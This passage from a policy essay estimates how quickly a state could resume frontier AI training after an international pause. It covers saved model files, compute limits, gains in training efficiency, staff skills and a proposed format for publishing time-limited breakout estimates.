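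FLOP is still the most practical end point for a breakout estimate. In an essay, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind criticize limits based on computing power at length, but accept that a developer roughly settles how much to use before training begins and that auditors can check the amount afterwards. Nobody can be sure of a model's loss or test scores until it has been trained. Governments could use those scores to decide whether a FLOP limit was still set at the right level.

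### Saved models

A trained model is a computer file. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. A state that stopped training but kept the file for its best model would be much like one that dismantled its warheads but stored the pits. It could run that model again as soon as it loaded the file onto enough chips.

States could also keep something less than a finished model. The times below are illustrative and are based on the earlier example of a training run that takes 145 days on 100,000 chips.

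| What the state kept | Training left to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | None | Hours to days |
| The model before reinforcement learning | About a tenth as much again | Two weeks |
| A copy saved halfway through the run | Half | 72 days |
| Only the code and data | All of it | 145 days |

The figure of a tenth comes from the essay by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers, who estimate that the extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 10% of the computing power already used to train GPT-4o. This extra training helped raise the score on a set of hard science questions from 48% to 77%. Companies have since increased this kind of training very quickly, so two weeks may be too short for a newer model.

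A saved model can also help train others. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the computing power to train. At that ratio, 145 days of training would fall to about four. But DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, and distillation usually produces a copy that needs less computing power, not a better model. Still, a state that had kept a large model but had few chips to run it on could use distillation to get much of that model's benefit.

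Published proposals mostly restrict new training and leave existing models alone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow AI services to continue under inspection, which would require keeping the model files they run on. Pachocki's limits would apply to models companies have not yet trained. The target of two to three years in *AI breakout time* goes further, because it would require governments to get rid of any existing model less than that far from dangerous AI.

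A treaty that allows old models must also state how it counts further training. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP amounts to about seven hours of training on 100,000 chips. If inspectors counted each run separately, a state could improve a saved model a little every day without exceeding the limit. If they added new training to the model's original total, a model that had taken 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train would already be over the limit, so any further training would be a violation.

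Inspectors could watch a company delete a model's files, but they could not show that nobody had copied them. Fetter had a similar worry about old warheads because production records had gaps, and copies of a file are even harder to count. No government could recall every copy of a model that its developer has released publicly. An estimate should therefore assume that every model the state has trained still exists somewhere. Chips offer a better check, because a state can do little with a large model unless it has many chips to run it.

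How much a saved model matters depends on where the agreement sets the limit. If it rolls AI back to an earlier level, a state with a saved frontier model can pass the limit almost at once. If it freezes AI at the current level, the saved model is legal, and the time to estimate is how long the state would need to produce a better one.

### Better methods

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given standard with less computing power. This lowers C in the formula for training time, so a run gets shorter even if the number of chips stays fixed. If efficiency triples each year, a run that takes 145 days at the start of a pause takes 48 days after one year and 16 after two. If the number of chips also doubles every nine months, the run takes about two and a half days after two years.

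The same gain would weaken a fixed legal limit on training compute. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had once needed 9×10²⁴ FLOP. To keep the capability of permitted models steady, governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.1×10²³ FLOP.

Threefold a year is a mid-range estimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, which would reduce 145 days to about 40 after two years. But their largest runs were 50 million times smaller than the one in the example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google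 DeepMind, derives efficiency from test scores and gets estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies, which would reduce 145 days to about a day and a half after two years.

All these figures come from years when companies were training ever larger models, and gains might slow under a halt. Some improvements help only at large scale. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a design saves almost nothing in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. If no one could do large runs, researchers would have trouble finding such improvements or knowing which ones worked. Davidson thinks this has little effect on current estimates because companies probably measure their progress every few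 months, when their runs have grown only a few times larger. That reasoning would not apply under the draft treaty, whose largest permitted run is 500 times smaller than the large run in Davidson's example.

Work on data might be easier to continue during a pause, because a state could keep collecting and filtering text and test the results on small models. That work would matter more if Patel and Han are right that most of the gain came from better data.

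OpenAI's recent history may show what happens when large-scale training stalls but research continues. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, its pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Its pretraining loss then began to fall seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, improvements could accumulate during a pause, and a state would use them on the day it resumed training.

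OpenAI's experience is only a partial guide, because its researchers still had large clusters for experiments. The loss figures also reflect any extra computing power it used, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tests on a small amount of text. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that methods stop improving when the largest models do. For a two-year halt, a range from no gain to a threefold gain each year seems fair, so the example run would take between 16 and 145 days.

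The direct way to measure the gain would be to train models with the old and new methods and compare how much computing power each needs to reach the same score. Outsiders can do this with published methods, as Patel and Han did, but companies keep their best methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard access can be even when a company is willing. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might have helped competitors. A government would have at least as much reason to hide its methods from a rival government.

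### Staff and skills

Nobody has halted frontier training for years and then restarted it, so there is no record of how fast the skills fade. Experience with American warhead production suggests that such skills can mostly disappear after about two decades without practice. AI skills might last longer in one respect, because a team can rerun old training code as written, while the makers of Fogbank had to rediscover a chemical process. Staff would also stay in practice if the agreement allowed them to run AI services and train small models.

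Very large training runs require skills that small ones do not. If gw is right, OpenAI, one of the best-funded companies in the field, spent two years failing to scale up, even though its staff were in place and nothing forbade it to try. A state returning after a long pause could easily have similar trouble. The division would then give a time that was much too short, as Iraq's six-month schedule did.

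Existing models might fill in for some of the missing researchers. The Rupture Brief reports Pachocki as saying that models now help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet direct a research programme. That is one company's own account, and outside evidence is inconclusive. Much of the unpublished evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

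The help Pachocki describes would suit a state trying to recover its earlier capabilities. If it had kept its records, it could give them to the models and ask for help repeating the work, so it would not need new ideas. If Pachocki is right, models of late 2026 could probably shorten that relearning, but they could not keep research moving at its former pace without people.

Pachocki's description may not hold for long, and a change could be hard to detect. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn about this measurement problem in the title of their paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A state that had deleted its best models would also lose their help with AI R&D.

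Inspectors could at least count the people who had worked on a large training run and were still in the field. They could also time a smaller, permitted run as a test, though success with a thousand chips would not prove that the team could manage 100,000. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs and how the company divides its computing power between uses. If governments agreed on a common method, regular publication of such figures would show how much a state still depended on its human researchers.

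### A format for estimates

A government or inspectorate could publish a range of AI breakout times for each end state, list the assumptions behind it and give a date on which it expires. A single number would mislead because so many of the inputs are uncertain.

The table applies this to the run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, or a later run that produces an equally capable model. It assumes an experienced team, no saved models above the limit, and efficiency gains ranging from none to threefold a year.

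| End state | At the start of a pause | After two years | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running other work | 2–6 months | 1 week to 6 months | 4 months |
| Chips under seal | 2–9 months | 1 week to 9 months | 8 months |
| Chips destroyed | 6–17 months | 4–17 months | 1 year |
| Factories closed too | More than 10 years | Several years or more | 2 years |

The lower ends of the ranges fall because methods may have improved, but the upper ends stay the same in case they haven't. Even closing chip factories gives less protection over time. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years about 11,000 chips could do the work of 100,000 in the same 145 days, and a state might have hidden that many.

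For the two end states in which chips survive, the estimate expires when the training time could have halved. With a threefold yearly gain and a fixed number of chips, this takes just under eight months. If the state's stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about four months. When the chips or factories are gone, construction takes up most of the time, so those estimates can last longer. The one- and two-year periods are judgements.

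An entry for sealed chips, issued on 1 January 2027, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start | The government's decision to resume |
| End point | A model equal to one trained with 5×10²⁶ FLOP by the methods of January 2027 |
| Chips | 100,000 H100-equivalents, under seal at declared sites |
| Saved models | None above the limit; if one exists, hours to days once enough chips are running |
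| Efficiency gain | None to threefold a year |
| Staff | Experienced team still available |
| Range | 2–9 months |
| Expires | Mid-August 2027 |

An estimate should also expire early if one of its assumptions fails, for example if someone publishes a much better training method or inspectors lose access to the chips. US agencies kept giving a range only three months wide for Iran after inspectors could no longer see its uranium. This rule would have required them to withdraw or widen that range.
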